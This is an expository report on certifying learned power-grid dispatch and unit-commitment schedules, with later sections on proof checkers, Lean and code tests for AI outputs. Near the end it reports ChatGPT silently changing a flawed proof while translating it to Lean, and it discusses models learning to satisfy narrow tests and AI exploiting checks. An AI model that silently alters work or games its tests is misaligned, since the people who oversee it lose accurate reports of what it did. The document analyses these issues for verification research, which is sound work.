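| 500 | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 0.23% |

On the 30-bus system, the cone relaxation alone cannot rule out that Ipopt's dispatch is 21% too expensive. The semidefinite bound proves that the dispatch is typically within about 0.03% of the minimum cost, so nearly all of the 21% gap comes from looseness in the cone relaxation. The number of buses is a poor predictor of this looseness, since the cone relaxation's gap is within 0.1% on 500 buses.

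Afrin and Ardakanian's 14-bus tests illustrate the opposite case. The solver's dispatches from a single starting point cost on average 13% more than the cheapest it found from five. At least that difference was true excess, so even a perfect bound could not have reduced the certified gap below it.

An operator needs to adjust these percentages before comparing them with the certified gaps of the linear models. Qiu and his co-authors divide the gap by the AC cost instead of the lower bound, so their 21.06% corresponds to a certified gap of 26.7%. They also report geometric means, which give less weight to the worst cases than ordinary averages do.

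### Learned bounds for both relaxations

The learned bounds in the table extend the linear method of predicting some dual values and completing the rest. The 2023 paper introduced this extension for the cone relaxation as the dual conic proxy, the first learned method to produce valid lower bounds for AC-OPF. Like the linear version, it is trained by raising the bound and needs no solved examples.

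For the semidefinite relaxation, Qiu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. A neural network predicts prices for active and reactive power at every bus, and some of the dual values for the line limits.
2. Direct formulas give the dual values for the flow equations, the rest of those for the line limits, and those for the generator limits.
3. The program assembles these values into a matrix, which has to be positive semidefinite for the bound to be valid.
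4. If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, the program adds its absolute value to every entry on the diagonal, which raises all the eigenvalues by that amount.

For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Adding 1 to both diagonal entries raises them to 4 and 0. In the grid problem, raising the dual values of the upper voltage limits produces this shift. This lowers the bound by the size of the shift times the sum of the squared voltage limits over all buses. With limits of 1.1, a shift of $1 lowers the bound by about $17 on 14 buses and $605 on 500. A prediction error in one part of the network can thus reduce the bound at every bus, even where the predictions were good.

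A learned bound therefore has two kinds of looseness, one from the relaxation and one from the prediction. On 30 buses, the learned cone bound is loose mainly because the relaxation is. The learned semidefinite bound is almost equally loose because the prediction loses almost 24 percentage points, even though the relaxation is nearly exact. The paper attributes this loss to the larger number of predicted values and the condition on the eigenvalues.

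On the 118-bus system, the learned semidefinite bound is 0.71% below the AC cost. Even a perfectly solved cone relaxation is 0.84% below it, so no cone proxy could match the semidefinite bound. On 300 buses, however, both learned bounds are more than 5% below the AC cost, so neither could certify that a dispatch is within 1% of optimal.

The 2023 paper reports that its networks compute bounds in milliseconds. The 2025 paper reports that its semidefinite proxy is several orders of magnitude faster than the solver Mosek, but omits the individual times for lack of space. On the 30- and 300-bus systems, solving the semidefinite problem gives a so much tighter bound that an operator might still prefer to wait for it.

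### Removing the dual cones

Rafiei and Chevalier work on the calculation of the cone bound itself, without a neural network. Each cone constraint has a group of dual values, consisting of two non-negative numbers d₁ and d₂ and a vector d, and these must satisfy

2 d₁ d₂ ≥ ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squares of the vector's entries. An algorithm that improves the dual values in small steps would normally have to restore this condition after each step.

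They prove that the two sides are always equal at the optimum. For the line limits and generator costs, increasing d₁ lowers the bound, so the best solution makes d₁ as small as the condition allows. For the voltage constraints, a strict inequality would force the voltages at both ends of the line to be zero, which no feasible operating point allows. The program can therefore replace d₁ with ‖d‖² / (2d₂). For example, if d is (3, 4) and d₂ is 5, d₁ is 2.5. This substitution removes the cone conditions, and the only remaining inequalities require certain numbers to be nonnegative.

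The new formula is unstable when d₂ is close to zero. To avoid this, they add a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the example gives d₁ = 25/10.1, or 2.475, which is slightly too small. The resulting "bound" can exceed the minimum of the relaxation, and on a 14-bus system it rose steadily as ε increased.

A final step repairs the result by recomputing d₁ without ε and setting the whole group to zero where d₂ is almost zero. Because all the variables have finite limits, the program can then absorb any remaining error in the dual conditions, as the linear completion does. The repaired bound is valid whatever ε was and wherever the solver stopped. On a 1,354-bus network, the repair takes less than a millisecond.

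They tested the method on seven systems with 3 to 1,354 buses. These are the times in seconds for the four largest, using the general-purpose solver Knitro for both forms of the dual problem:

| Buses | Without dual cones, Knitro | With dual cones, Knitro | Cone relaxation, Mosek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 1.27 | 7.77 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 2.13 | 240.46 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 4.38 | 61.21 | 0.94 |
| 1,354 | 15.64 | 703.78 | 3.43 |

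On the largest system, Knitro was 45 times faster without the cones. Mosek, which specialises in cone problems, was faster still, and Rafiei and Chevalier claim no advantage over it. They aim to prepare for methods that run on GPUs, but they have not yet tested one.

With Knitro, the repaired bounds matched the minimum of the relaxation to within 0.00%, but the gap between the relaxation and the AC cost can still be 21%, as on the 30-bus system. The repair is most useful when the solver fails. On the 1,354-bus system, Ipopt reached its iteration limit after 83 minutes, and the repaired bound was poor but still correct, at 18% below the relaxation's minimum.

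### Bounds from intervals

Interval bound propagation is a much simpler way to get a bound. It starts with the range of each generator's output and each flexible demand and applies interval arithmetic to the cost calculation, without dual values or a search. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* applies it to a market model that includes line outages. The model maximises market surplus, which is the value of the electricity to customers minus generation costs and penalties, and the method gives an upper bound on this surplus. Because the model uses DC equations, the results don't bound AC costs.

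For systems with up to 617 buses, the average gap between the bound and the optimum was below 4% at every size, but the largest individual gap was 22.56%. At 617 buses, the method was on average 15,000 times faster than the solver Gurobi. Gurobi ran into memory limits on larger systems, so the gap there is unknown. For 8,316 buses and 6,289 outages, computing a bound for one time period took 23.8 seconds on average.

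The gap in market surplus can be small even when the bound on cost is useless. Suppose customers in the two-bus example value their 200 MW at $1,000 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest dispatch costs $5,500, so the best surplus is $194,500. Interval bound propagation bounds each quantity separately. The lowest generation cost is zero, because both generators can be off, and the lowest shortage penalty is also zero, because the generators can meet the demand. The method doesn't account for the fact that these can't happen together, so its upper bound on surplus is $200,000. The gap is only 2.8%, although the bound treats all the electricity as free. The published gaps may be small partly for this reason.

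If the upper bound on surplus is negative, no dispatch in the model can have a positive surplus. The method proved this for at least one time period in all 25 of the 2,000-bus cases and in 12 of the 25 cases with 8,316 buses. An operator could use this kind of bound to rule out such scenarios before running a solver, but not to certify that a dispatch is within 1% of optimal.

### When a feasible dispatch has a large gap

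Suppose a learned dispatch for the 30-bus system passes the full power flow check, and the cone relaxation gives it a certified gap of 27%. The dispatch then respects the limits of the AC model, and no feasible dispatch is more than about 21% cheaper. The gap alone is no reason to reject it, because even the cheapest feasible dispatch on this system would typically have a gap of about the same size.

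The operator can use two methods to narrow down how much of the gap is excess cost. A stronger relaxation may raise the bound, as the semidefinite relaxation does on this system. A local solver that starts from the learned dispatch, or from several other points, may find a cheaper dispatch, which would prove that part of the gap was excess cost. If neither method helps, the question stays open, and for some networks the answer may be impractical to compute.

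Past cases can suggest which to try first. The data published by Klamkin and colleagues include both the AC solution and the cone relaxation for every feasible case, so a user can measure the usual gap between a solver's dispatch and the cone bound on a given network. In Qiu and colleagues' 30-bus tests, this gap averaged 21% of the AC cost, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A gap of 22% for a learned dispatch would look normal there, but 35% would be a good reason to look for a cheaper dispatch.

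## Learned unit commitment on the EPRI benchmark

Like AC optimal power flow, unit commitment is nonconvex, here because of its on/off decisions. The lower bound from a single set of dual values can therefore be well below the minimum cost, and solvers close the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Many learned methods save time by skipping some of those cases, but then the solver's proof doesn't cover the skipped cases.

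The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, ran a public competition called AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment, whose first phase lasted from November 2025 to March 2026. In slides for a March webcast, EPRI (2026) says the aim is to speed up production cost models, which planners use to simulate how a grid operates under many scenarios.

The test system is a simplified model of the Irish grid. It has 51 thermal units, 15 hydro plants, 13 batteries, one pumped-storage plant, and combined wind and solar output, all at a single bus, so there are no line limits. Each of the 2,621 cases covers 72 hours, with demand, wind and sunshine known in advance. Each case therefore has 3,672 on/off decisions for the thermal units, with about 10¹¹⁰⁵ possible combinations.

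Tang (2026), a participant, says in the talk *Operations Research Meets AI* that a conventional solver takes about 100 seconds per case. The hope was to get near-optimal schedules in about one second. The organisers scored the entries on cost and speed, using 504 cases that the participants had not seen.

### Checking a schedule

A proposed schedule is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each unit and a column for each hour. It has to pass three kinds of test:

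- **Minimum up and down times.** A unit that starts must stay on for a certain number of hours, and a unit that stops must stay off for a certain number. A checker measures each run of ones or zeros, including the hours before the schedule begins.
- **Capacity.** In every hour, the running units must be able to produce enough to meet the demand that wind, solar, hydro and storage leave over. Their minimum outputs must not add up to more than the system can use or store.
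- **Ramps.** The running units must be able to change their output fast enough to follow demand from one hour to the next.

Hourly totals aren't enough for the last two tests, because ramps and batteries link all 72 hours. If the sender includes a dispatch, the checker can compare every output with its limits. Otherwise, a solver has to fix the on/off decisions and search for a feasible dispatch. This is a linear problem that takes well under a second here, and if no feasible dispatch exists, a Farkas certificate can prove it.

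*A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition entry that finished fourth among 123 teams. The team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on more than 420,000 cases. On 500 competition cases, it predicted about 98% of the on/off decisions correctly, but only 31.6% of its raw schedules were feasible. Each schedule has 3,672 decisions, so 98% accuracy leaves about 73 mistakes, and one can be enough to violate a unit's minimum up time.

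The repair first lengthens any running or idle period that is too short, and switches on the cheapest units in hours that lack capacity or ramping. It then switches off expensive units that the schedule doesn't need and solves the dispatch problem to confirm that the result is feasible. Finally, it trims hours at the start or end of a running period if the unit contributes little in them. All 500 repaired schedules were feasible, with a median cost 0.25% above that of the solver's schedules.

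### How branching proves a minimum

An example with two units and one hour shows why on/off decisions need a longer proof. Demand is 100 MW. Unit 1 costs $1,500 when on, plus $10 per megawatt-hour, and can produce up to 150 MW. Unit 2 costs $30 per megawatt-hour, with no fixed cost, and can produce up to 100 MW.

Running unit 1 alone costs 1,500 + 100 × 10 = $2,500, and running unit 2 alone costs $3,000. Running both would add unit 2's expensive energy without saving unit 1's fixed cost, so the optimum is $2,500.

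The linear relaxation lets unit 1 be partly on. To produce 100 of its possible 150 MW, it needs to be only two-thirds on, so the relaxation counts $1,000 of its fixed cost and $1,000 for energy. The relaxation's minimum is therefore $2,000, and even the optimal schedule has a certified gap of 25%.

Changing the prices can't raise this bound. At a price of $20, unit 1 just recovers its full cost when it runs at 150 MW. Each dollar above that adds $100 to the demand term but $150 to unit 1's profit, so the bound falls.

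Branch and bound splits the problem into one case with unit 1 off and another with unit 1 on. Each case gets its own price, and the bound follows from the same formula as in the two-bus example:

| Case | Price | Demand term | Unit 1 term | Unit 2 term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 undecided | $20 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Unit 1 off | $30 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Unit 1 on | $10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | $2,500 |

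Every schedule belongs to one of the last two cases, so none can cost less than $2,500.

With more units, the solver splits the cases repeatedly, forming a tree. The certificate is the list of final cases with dual values for each. To check it, the recipient confirms that the cases cover every possibility, recomputes each bound, and takes the lowest. A case with no feasible dispatch needs a Farkas certificate instead of a bound. For example, if demand were 120 MW, the case with unit 1 off would be impossible, because unit 2 can produce only 100 MW.

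The solver doesn't have to split a case whose bound is close enough to the cost of the best known schedule. The competition's reference solutions used a tolerance of 0.25%, which keeps the tree much smaller than a full list of schedules. The tree can still grow exponentially in the worst case, and solvers normally report only the final bound, so most users trust the solver instead of checking the tree.

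Solvers also shorten the proof by adding constraints that rule out fractional solutions but no schedule worth considering. In the example, unit 1 never needs to produce more than the demand of 100 MW. If the model limits unit 1's output to 100 MW times its on/off variable, a value of two-thirds allows only 66.7 MW, and the relaxation gives $2,500 without any branching. According to Tang, tighter constraints give better bounds but make each linear problem larger, while a more compact model makes each one faster to solve but needs a larger tree.

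A mistake in such a constraint can make the proof false. If the 100 MW limit were wrongly set to 90 MW, the solver would reject the $2,500 schedule and "prove" a minimum of $2,700. Tang found an error of this kind in Argonne National Laboratory's *UnitCommitment.jl* (2025), the software that produced the competition's reference solutions. He had written a greedy algorithm, which chooses units by fixed rules without machine learning. Its schedules cost about 10% more than the optimum, and the software wrongly classified one of them as infeasible.

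Tang traced this to a sign error in a constraint for units that can start in one hour and stop in the next. Version 0.4.2 of the software fixed the error, which came from a typo in a 2020 research paper. The error affected only a special case, so it may have changed few of the reference solutions, but a solver would have reported a normal gap for all of them.

### A proof for part of the problem

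Suppose a trained predictor predicts with high confidence that unit 1 should be off, and the program fixes that decision before calling the solver. The solver can then use only unit 2, and it returns a schedule that costs $3,000, a lower bound of $3,000 and a gap of zero, although the schedule costs 20% more than the optimal one.

The solver has correctly proved that no schedule with unit 1 off costs less than $3,000. But fixing decisions is a restriction, the opposite of a relaxation. It removes schedules, so the minimum cost can rise but cannot fall. The schedule is still feasible for the full problem, but the lower bound may not be valid for the full problem.

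*Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) describes a method in which a large language model chooses some on/off decisions to fix and a solver optimises the rest. The paper openly states that its optimality claim applies "within the reduced feasible region", but a reader who knows only the title could easily take the guarantee to cover the original problem.

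To get a bound for the full problem, one has to account for the schedules that the predictor excluded. The example allows three ways of doing this:

| Method | Lower bound | Certified gap of the $3,000 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the restricted problem's price of $30 | $1,500 | 100% |
| Solve the full linear relaxation | $2,000 | 50% |
| Also bound the case with unit 1 on | $2,500 | 20% |

The first method needs no further search for prices. At $30, unit 1 could earn $1,500 after its fixed cost by running at 150 MW, so the bound is $3,000 − $1,500 = $1,500. On a single-bus system with many hours, the method uses the price for each hour to calculate each unit's most profitable schedule separately. The bound is valid for any prices, as in the linear case.

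The restricted solve has already covered the case with unit 1 off, so the third method completes the tree by solving the case with unit 1 on. This gives the exact excess here, and the solution is also the better schedule.

Bounding the excluded schedules gets harder when a predictor fixes thousands of decisions. These schedules differ from the prediction in at least one fixed decision, which a single linear constraint can express by requiring the changes to add up to at least one. But a relaxation can satisfy that constraint by changing a hundred decisions by 0.01 each, so the bound may be hardly better than that of the full relaxation. Improving it further requires branching on the fixed decisions, which the prediction was meant to avoid.

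### The winning entry

The competition's winners used this kind of restriction. Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fix*, predict the probability that each unit is on in each hour. They fix the decisions with very high or very low probabilities and leave the rest to a solver.

Their main contribution is a way to choose how confident a prediction has to be. Each generator gets its own pair of thresholds, because a wrong decision about one unit may cost far more than the same mistake about another. The tuning works as follows:

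1. Start with thresholds that fix every decision.
2. For each of a set of solved validation cases, test whether the remaining choices still allow a schedule within a tolerance, such as 1%, of the known cost.
3. If they don't, find small groups of fixed decisions that would have to be free, and widen the thresholds enough to free one of the groups.
4. Repeat until every validation case passes.

They then tested the method on 525 other cases. In this version, the probabilities come from the 50 most similar past cases, with closer ones counting more:

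| Method | Feasible | Mean gap | Worst gap | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solver | 100% | 0.19% | 0.25% | 1 |
| Fix every decision | 11% | 79% | 99% | 421 |
| Fix below 10% or above 90% | 100% | 2.73% | 96% | 14 |
| Fix below 1% or above 99% | 100% | 0.21% | 1.13% | 4 |
| Tuned thresholds, 10% tolerance | 98.7% | 1.56% | 74% | 60 |
| Tuned thresholds, 1% tolerance | 99.8% | 0.48% | 6.63% | 21 |

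The last row gives the headline result, a mean gap of 0.48% and a speed-up of 20.8 times. The winning entry used a different predictor, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. In the paper's tests with the same 1% tolerance, that version was 52.7 times faster, with a mean gap of 0.33% and a worst gap of 3.74%, but it failed to give a feasible schedule in about ten of the 525 cases, compared with one for the version in the table.

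The tuning enforces the 1% tolerance only on the validation cases, so new cases can exceed it, as the worst gap of 6.63% shows. The averages also exclude the infeasible cases, but there are too few of these to affect the last row much.

The other rows show that the mean gap is a poor guide to the worst case. Fixing decisions at 10% and 90% gave a mean gap of 2.73%, but the worst schedule cost about 25 times the lower bound. Fritz and colleagues divide the gap by the schedule's cost instead of the bound, so their percentages cannot exceed 100. A cost this high probably comes from the penalty for unserved load, in which case a "feasible" schedule here may still leave some people without power.

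The mean speed-up also overstates the time saved on a whole batch, because it averages the ratios for individual cases and a few very large ratios raise it. The full solver took 60.35 seconds per case on average and the learned method took 4.70, so the learned method would finish the whole batch about 13 times faster.

The gaps in the table are certified for the full problem, if one trusts the solver. But the bounds come from running the full solver on every test case, which took a minute on average and almost 16 minutes at worst. In normal use, nobody would run the full solver, so the user would have only the bound for the restricted problem.

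A planner could estimate the typical error by solving a random sample of cases in full, but a market operator needs a bound on the error in tomorrow's schedule. Even a small optimality gap would leave each generator's earnings uncertain, since near-optimal schedules can lead to very different payments.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, published in October 2026, tests whether agents can schedule the units without a solver. The study simplifies the problem to the 51 thermal units, leaving out hydro and storage, and evaluates the agents on 100 new cases.

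Agents that learned from scratch kept about twice as many units running as the optimal schedule, at 39% to 64% higher cost. The comparison is sound because a solver's reference schedules for the same thermal-only problem were within 0.46% of a lower bound on cost in every case.

A simple rule did much better. It switches on units in order of average cost until their capacity exceeds demand by a chosen margin. Its schedules cost 1.6% to 7% more than the optimum, or 10% to 24% more with a price on unserved energy.

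The researchers attribute the extra units to the random changes an agent makes to each unit separately during training. If the agent switches off a unit that the system needs, the penalty is $12,533 for each megawatt-hour of unserved load, while running an unneeded unit typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 per hour. The agent therefore learns to run spare units in case a random change switches off a needed one, and it keeps running them after the random changes stop. To test this explanation, the researchers added random switching to the training of an agent that used few units. Its average rose from 15 running units to between 17 and 19.

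Training an agent to imitate a solver's schedules, then letting it improve in small steps, gave better results. The agent's schedules cost 2.6% more than the optimum, or about 5% more when unserved energy is included.

The same agent was more useful as a guide for a solver. The researchers fixed units as off wherever the agent gave them a very low probability of being on, and let the solver decide the rest:

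| Agent | Fix as off below | Speed-up | Mean excess | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and improvement | 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Imitation and improvement | 2% | 6.6 | 0.19% | 4.5% |
| Imitation and improvement | 5% | 8.5 | 0.25% | 5.5% |
| Imitation only | 0.1% | 5.7 | 0.23% | 27.9% |
| Imitation only | 2% | 17.0 | 4.47% | 78.1% |

The means in the first imitation-only row seem close to the better agent's, but the worst excess in that row is 27.9%. The imitation-only agent was never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes, which may be why its confidence was a poorer guide to what was safe to fix.

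These percentages compare each schedule with the best one that any unrestricted solver run found in 100 seconds, not with a lower bound. Since the reference schedules were within 0.46% of a bound, the true excess could be up to about half a percentage point larger in the hardest cases.

The solver can also use a learned schedule as a starting point. This excludes no solutions, so the final bound covers the full problem. In this study, such a warm start made the solver only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster, because most of the time goes into raising the lower bound. Fixing decisions saves more time, largely because it leaves the solver less to prove.

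Za'ter and colleagues gained much more from a warm start, which made their solver about 19 times faster after the repair. Also fixing the high-confidence decisions raised the speedup to about 68 times. Their solver could stop at a gap of 0.25% instead of 0.1%, which may explain part of the difference. With the wider gap, the bound doesn't have to rise as far, so a good schedule is more likely to end the search.

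### What a cost ratio can hide

The competition judged cost by the ratio of a schedule's cost to that of the reference solution. The ratio can fall below 1 because the reference is a schedule that a solver found, which may not be optimal. About 20% of Za'ter and colleagues' final schedules were cheaper than those of the solver they used for comparison, which had stopped within its tolerance of the optimum.

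The ratio also depends on whether both schedules solve the same problem. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the agents had only thermal units, but the competition's reference solutions also used hydro and storage, which supplied about 7% of the energy and left less for thermal units to produce. Even the best thermal-only schedule had a median ratio of 1.09, so an agent could find that schedule and still appear 9% too expensive.

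Cost also depends on how output is divided among the running units. With the solver's on/off schedules, the dispatch method that looks four hours ahead gave the ratio of 1.09. Spreading the load in proportion to each unit's spare capacity, much like the proportional repair for learned dispatches, gave 1.13, a 3.6% higher cost with the same on/off decisions.

Leaving load unserved can improve the ratio, because the ratio includes only generation and start-up costs. The agent that only imitated the solver produced schedules 0.9% cheaper than the optimum by failing to serve 1.4% of demand. When the unserved energy is also priced, its schedules cost about three and a half times as much as the optimum.

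*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* recommends comparing a learned schedule with an optimum for the same problem, and reporting unserved energy and the dispatch method alongside the cost. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still needs a lower bound on cost to show how much cheaper an undiscovered schedule could be. If a predictor fixes some of the decisions, that bound has to come from the original problem, before any were fixed.

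## The same split in proofs, code and other AI outputs

Most of the methods so far follow a pattern that computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A complicated program that nobody has to trust proposes an answer, and a much simpler program accepts or rejects it. The pattern also matters for mathematical proofs and software, which AI systems now write faster than people can read. As with dispatch, claims that cover every alternative or every input are the hard ones to check.

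### Program checkers and witnesses

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) proposed checking each answer as a program produces it, because tests on sample inputs give little assurance about the next input and proving a whole program correct is usually too hard. Users of a learned dispatch have the same three options: they can measure average accuracy on test cases, audit the network's worst case, or check a certificate for each dispatch.

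One of their checkers handles a program that compares the layouts of two networks. Two layouts are the same if someone could relabel the buses of one network to get the other. A "yes" has a short proof, which is the relabelling itself. A "no" covers every possible relabelling, and 20 buses have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The checker tests a "no" by putting more questions to the same program:

1. Toss a coin to choose one of the two networks.
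2. Relabel its buses at random, and ask the program whether the result has the same layout as the first network.
3. Reject the original "no" if the reply is wrong, meaning a "no" when the coin chose the first network or a "yes" when it chose the second.
4. Repeat 20 times.

If the layouts differ, a correct program gets every round right. If they are the same, the relabelled copy could equally have come from either network, so the program can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right each round. A false "no" therefore passes all 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million. The checker never has to compare the layouts itself, but the test depends on this particular symmetry, and the cost of a dispatch has no obvious equivalent.

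A more general approach is to make the program return a proof with each answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer call such a proof a witness in their survey *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). A standard example is deciding whether the buses of a network can be divided into two groups so that every line joins one group to the other. The witness is the two groups if the division is possible, or a loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle, if it isn't. A short program can check either one. Dual values and Farkas weights are also witnesses.

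George Necula applied the idea to software from untrusted senders in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The sender attaches a proof that the code obeys a safety rule, for example that it never reads or writes memory outside its own area. The receiving computer derives from the code a logical formula that is true only if the code is safe, and checks that the proof establishes this formula. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula changes and the old proof normally no longer establishes it. If it still does, the altered code is also safe. As with the prices in a dispatch certificate, a hostile sender can only cause a rejection. The proof covers only the safety rule, so a safe program that does nothing useful also passes.

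### Mathematical proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement and its proof are both code. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of the proof against fixed rules. The recipient also has to check that the proof has no added axioms and no gaps, since Lean lets authors fill gaps with a placeholder while drafting. After these checks, it makes no difference whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof.

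OpenAI has published results both with and without such proofs. All ten results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) came with one. On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model wrote them during an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to repository data reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

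The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

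When a result has no Lean proof, someone has to read the argument, and few people are able to. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been formally verified.

Formalising a result need not take much longer than finding it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

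The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a Lean proof that the $5,800 dispatch from the two-bus example is within 1% of the cheapest. They write the claim as "there is a valid lower bound for which (cost − bound) / bound is at most 0.01". Prices of zero at both buses give a valid bound of $0. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the formal gap is zero and the claim has a correct proof, although the dispatch is 5.5% too expensive. The statement should have required a positive bound, and only a person who knows what a gap is for would notice the omission.

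Such mistakes are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a shared collection of open problems in Lean, invites contributors on its Reservoir page to fix wrongly formalised statements.

A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the resulting proof passed Lean's check. The Lean proof correctly establishes the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

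They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but has to check any lemma from the paper separately before building on it.

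Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the hardness results for AC networks, this claim is about the general problem, and a specialist can still compare one theorem and its definitions with the Lean version. That is far less work than reading the whole proof.

Some claims about a result, such as its novelty, aren't part of the formal statement, so a Lean proof can't settle them. OpenAI originally said that the problems behind its ten August results had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

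A proof that stays private doesn't help anyone outside the company that holds it. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof unpublished while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Tests for code

Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's author expects.

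Suppose an AI has written the repair step for the two generators at a single bus. The generators can produce up to 100 and 200 MW, the predicted outputs are 60 and 90 MW, and demand is 180 MW. There are several ways to test the result:

- A test that only adds up the outputs accepts −20 and 200 MW, which is impossible.
- A test that requires exactly 68 and 112 MW, the result of the proportional repair, rejects 100 and 80 MW, which is feasible and $960 cheaper.
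- A test of the total and of both generators' limits accepts the two feasible answers and rejects the impossible one.

Even the last test covers only one input. A program that can raise outputs but not lower them would pass it, then fail the first time the predicted total is too high.

Overly narrow tests have distorted SWE-bench Verified, a leading measure of AI coding ability. It has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software, and tests decide whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could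 pass those tasks from memory.

Rejecting a good learned dispatch only uses some extra solver time. In a benchmark, rejecting a correct answer unfairly lowers the model's score. In training, it can do more harm, because the model learns to produce whatever the tests accept.

David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK funding agency ARIA, argues in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every input. This advantage is limited to the property proved. One can prove that the proportional repair balances supply and demand within the generators' limits for every input that allows it, but that proof doesn't cover cost, and the repaired dispatch in the example still cost 16% too much.

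### Easy to check, easy to learn

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify, because a fast, reliable check can also serve as a training signal. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

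Linear economic dispatch has nearly all of them. The gap between cost and bound is quick to compute, even in large batches, and gives a number rather than a pass or fail. The gap tracks the dispatch's quality less closely, because errors in the predicted prices also widen it.

Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests does for a programming exercise. Training a network to predict dual values does the same for dispatch. Other tasks remain hard to check. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

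His main example of success is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions and keeps the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side length one. A computer can easily check that the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon, so AlphaEvolve can keep improving its solutions. But these checks don't prove that a smaller hexagon is impossible.

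The same is true of AC optimal power flow, where an AI could learn to find cheaper feasible dispatches without any lower bound on the cost. Wei's argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI to find better AC dispatches, but a weaker reason to expect it to prove that they are near the minimum cost.

### Whether checking is easier in general

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking something is not always easier than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. He expects checking to be hard when the checker has to handle any input, especially one chosen by an adversary, because the defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that the attacker can hide in one place.

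Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replies that a customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. He adds that a security hole may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. AI systems could therefore help people oversee other AI systems.

Others in the same discussion objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows that none remain. Wentworth also pointed out that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hardest to demonstrate, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

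The four claims about a dispatch show where each of them is right:

| Claim | What refutes it | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatch is feasible | One broken limit | A test of every limit |
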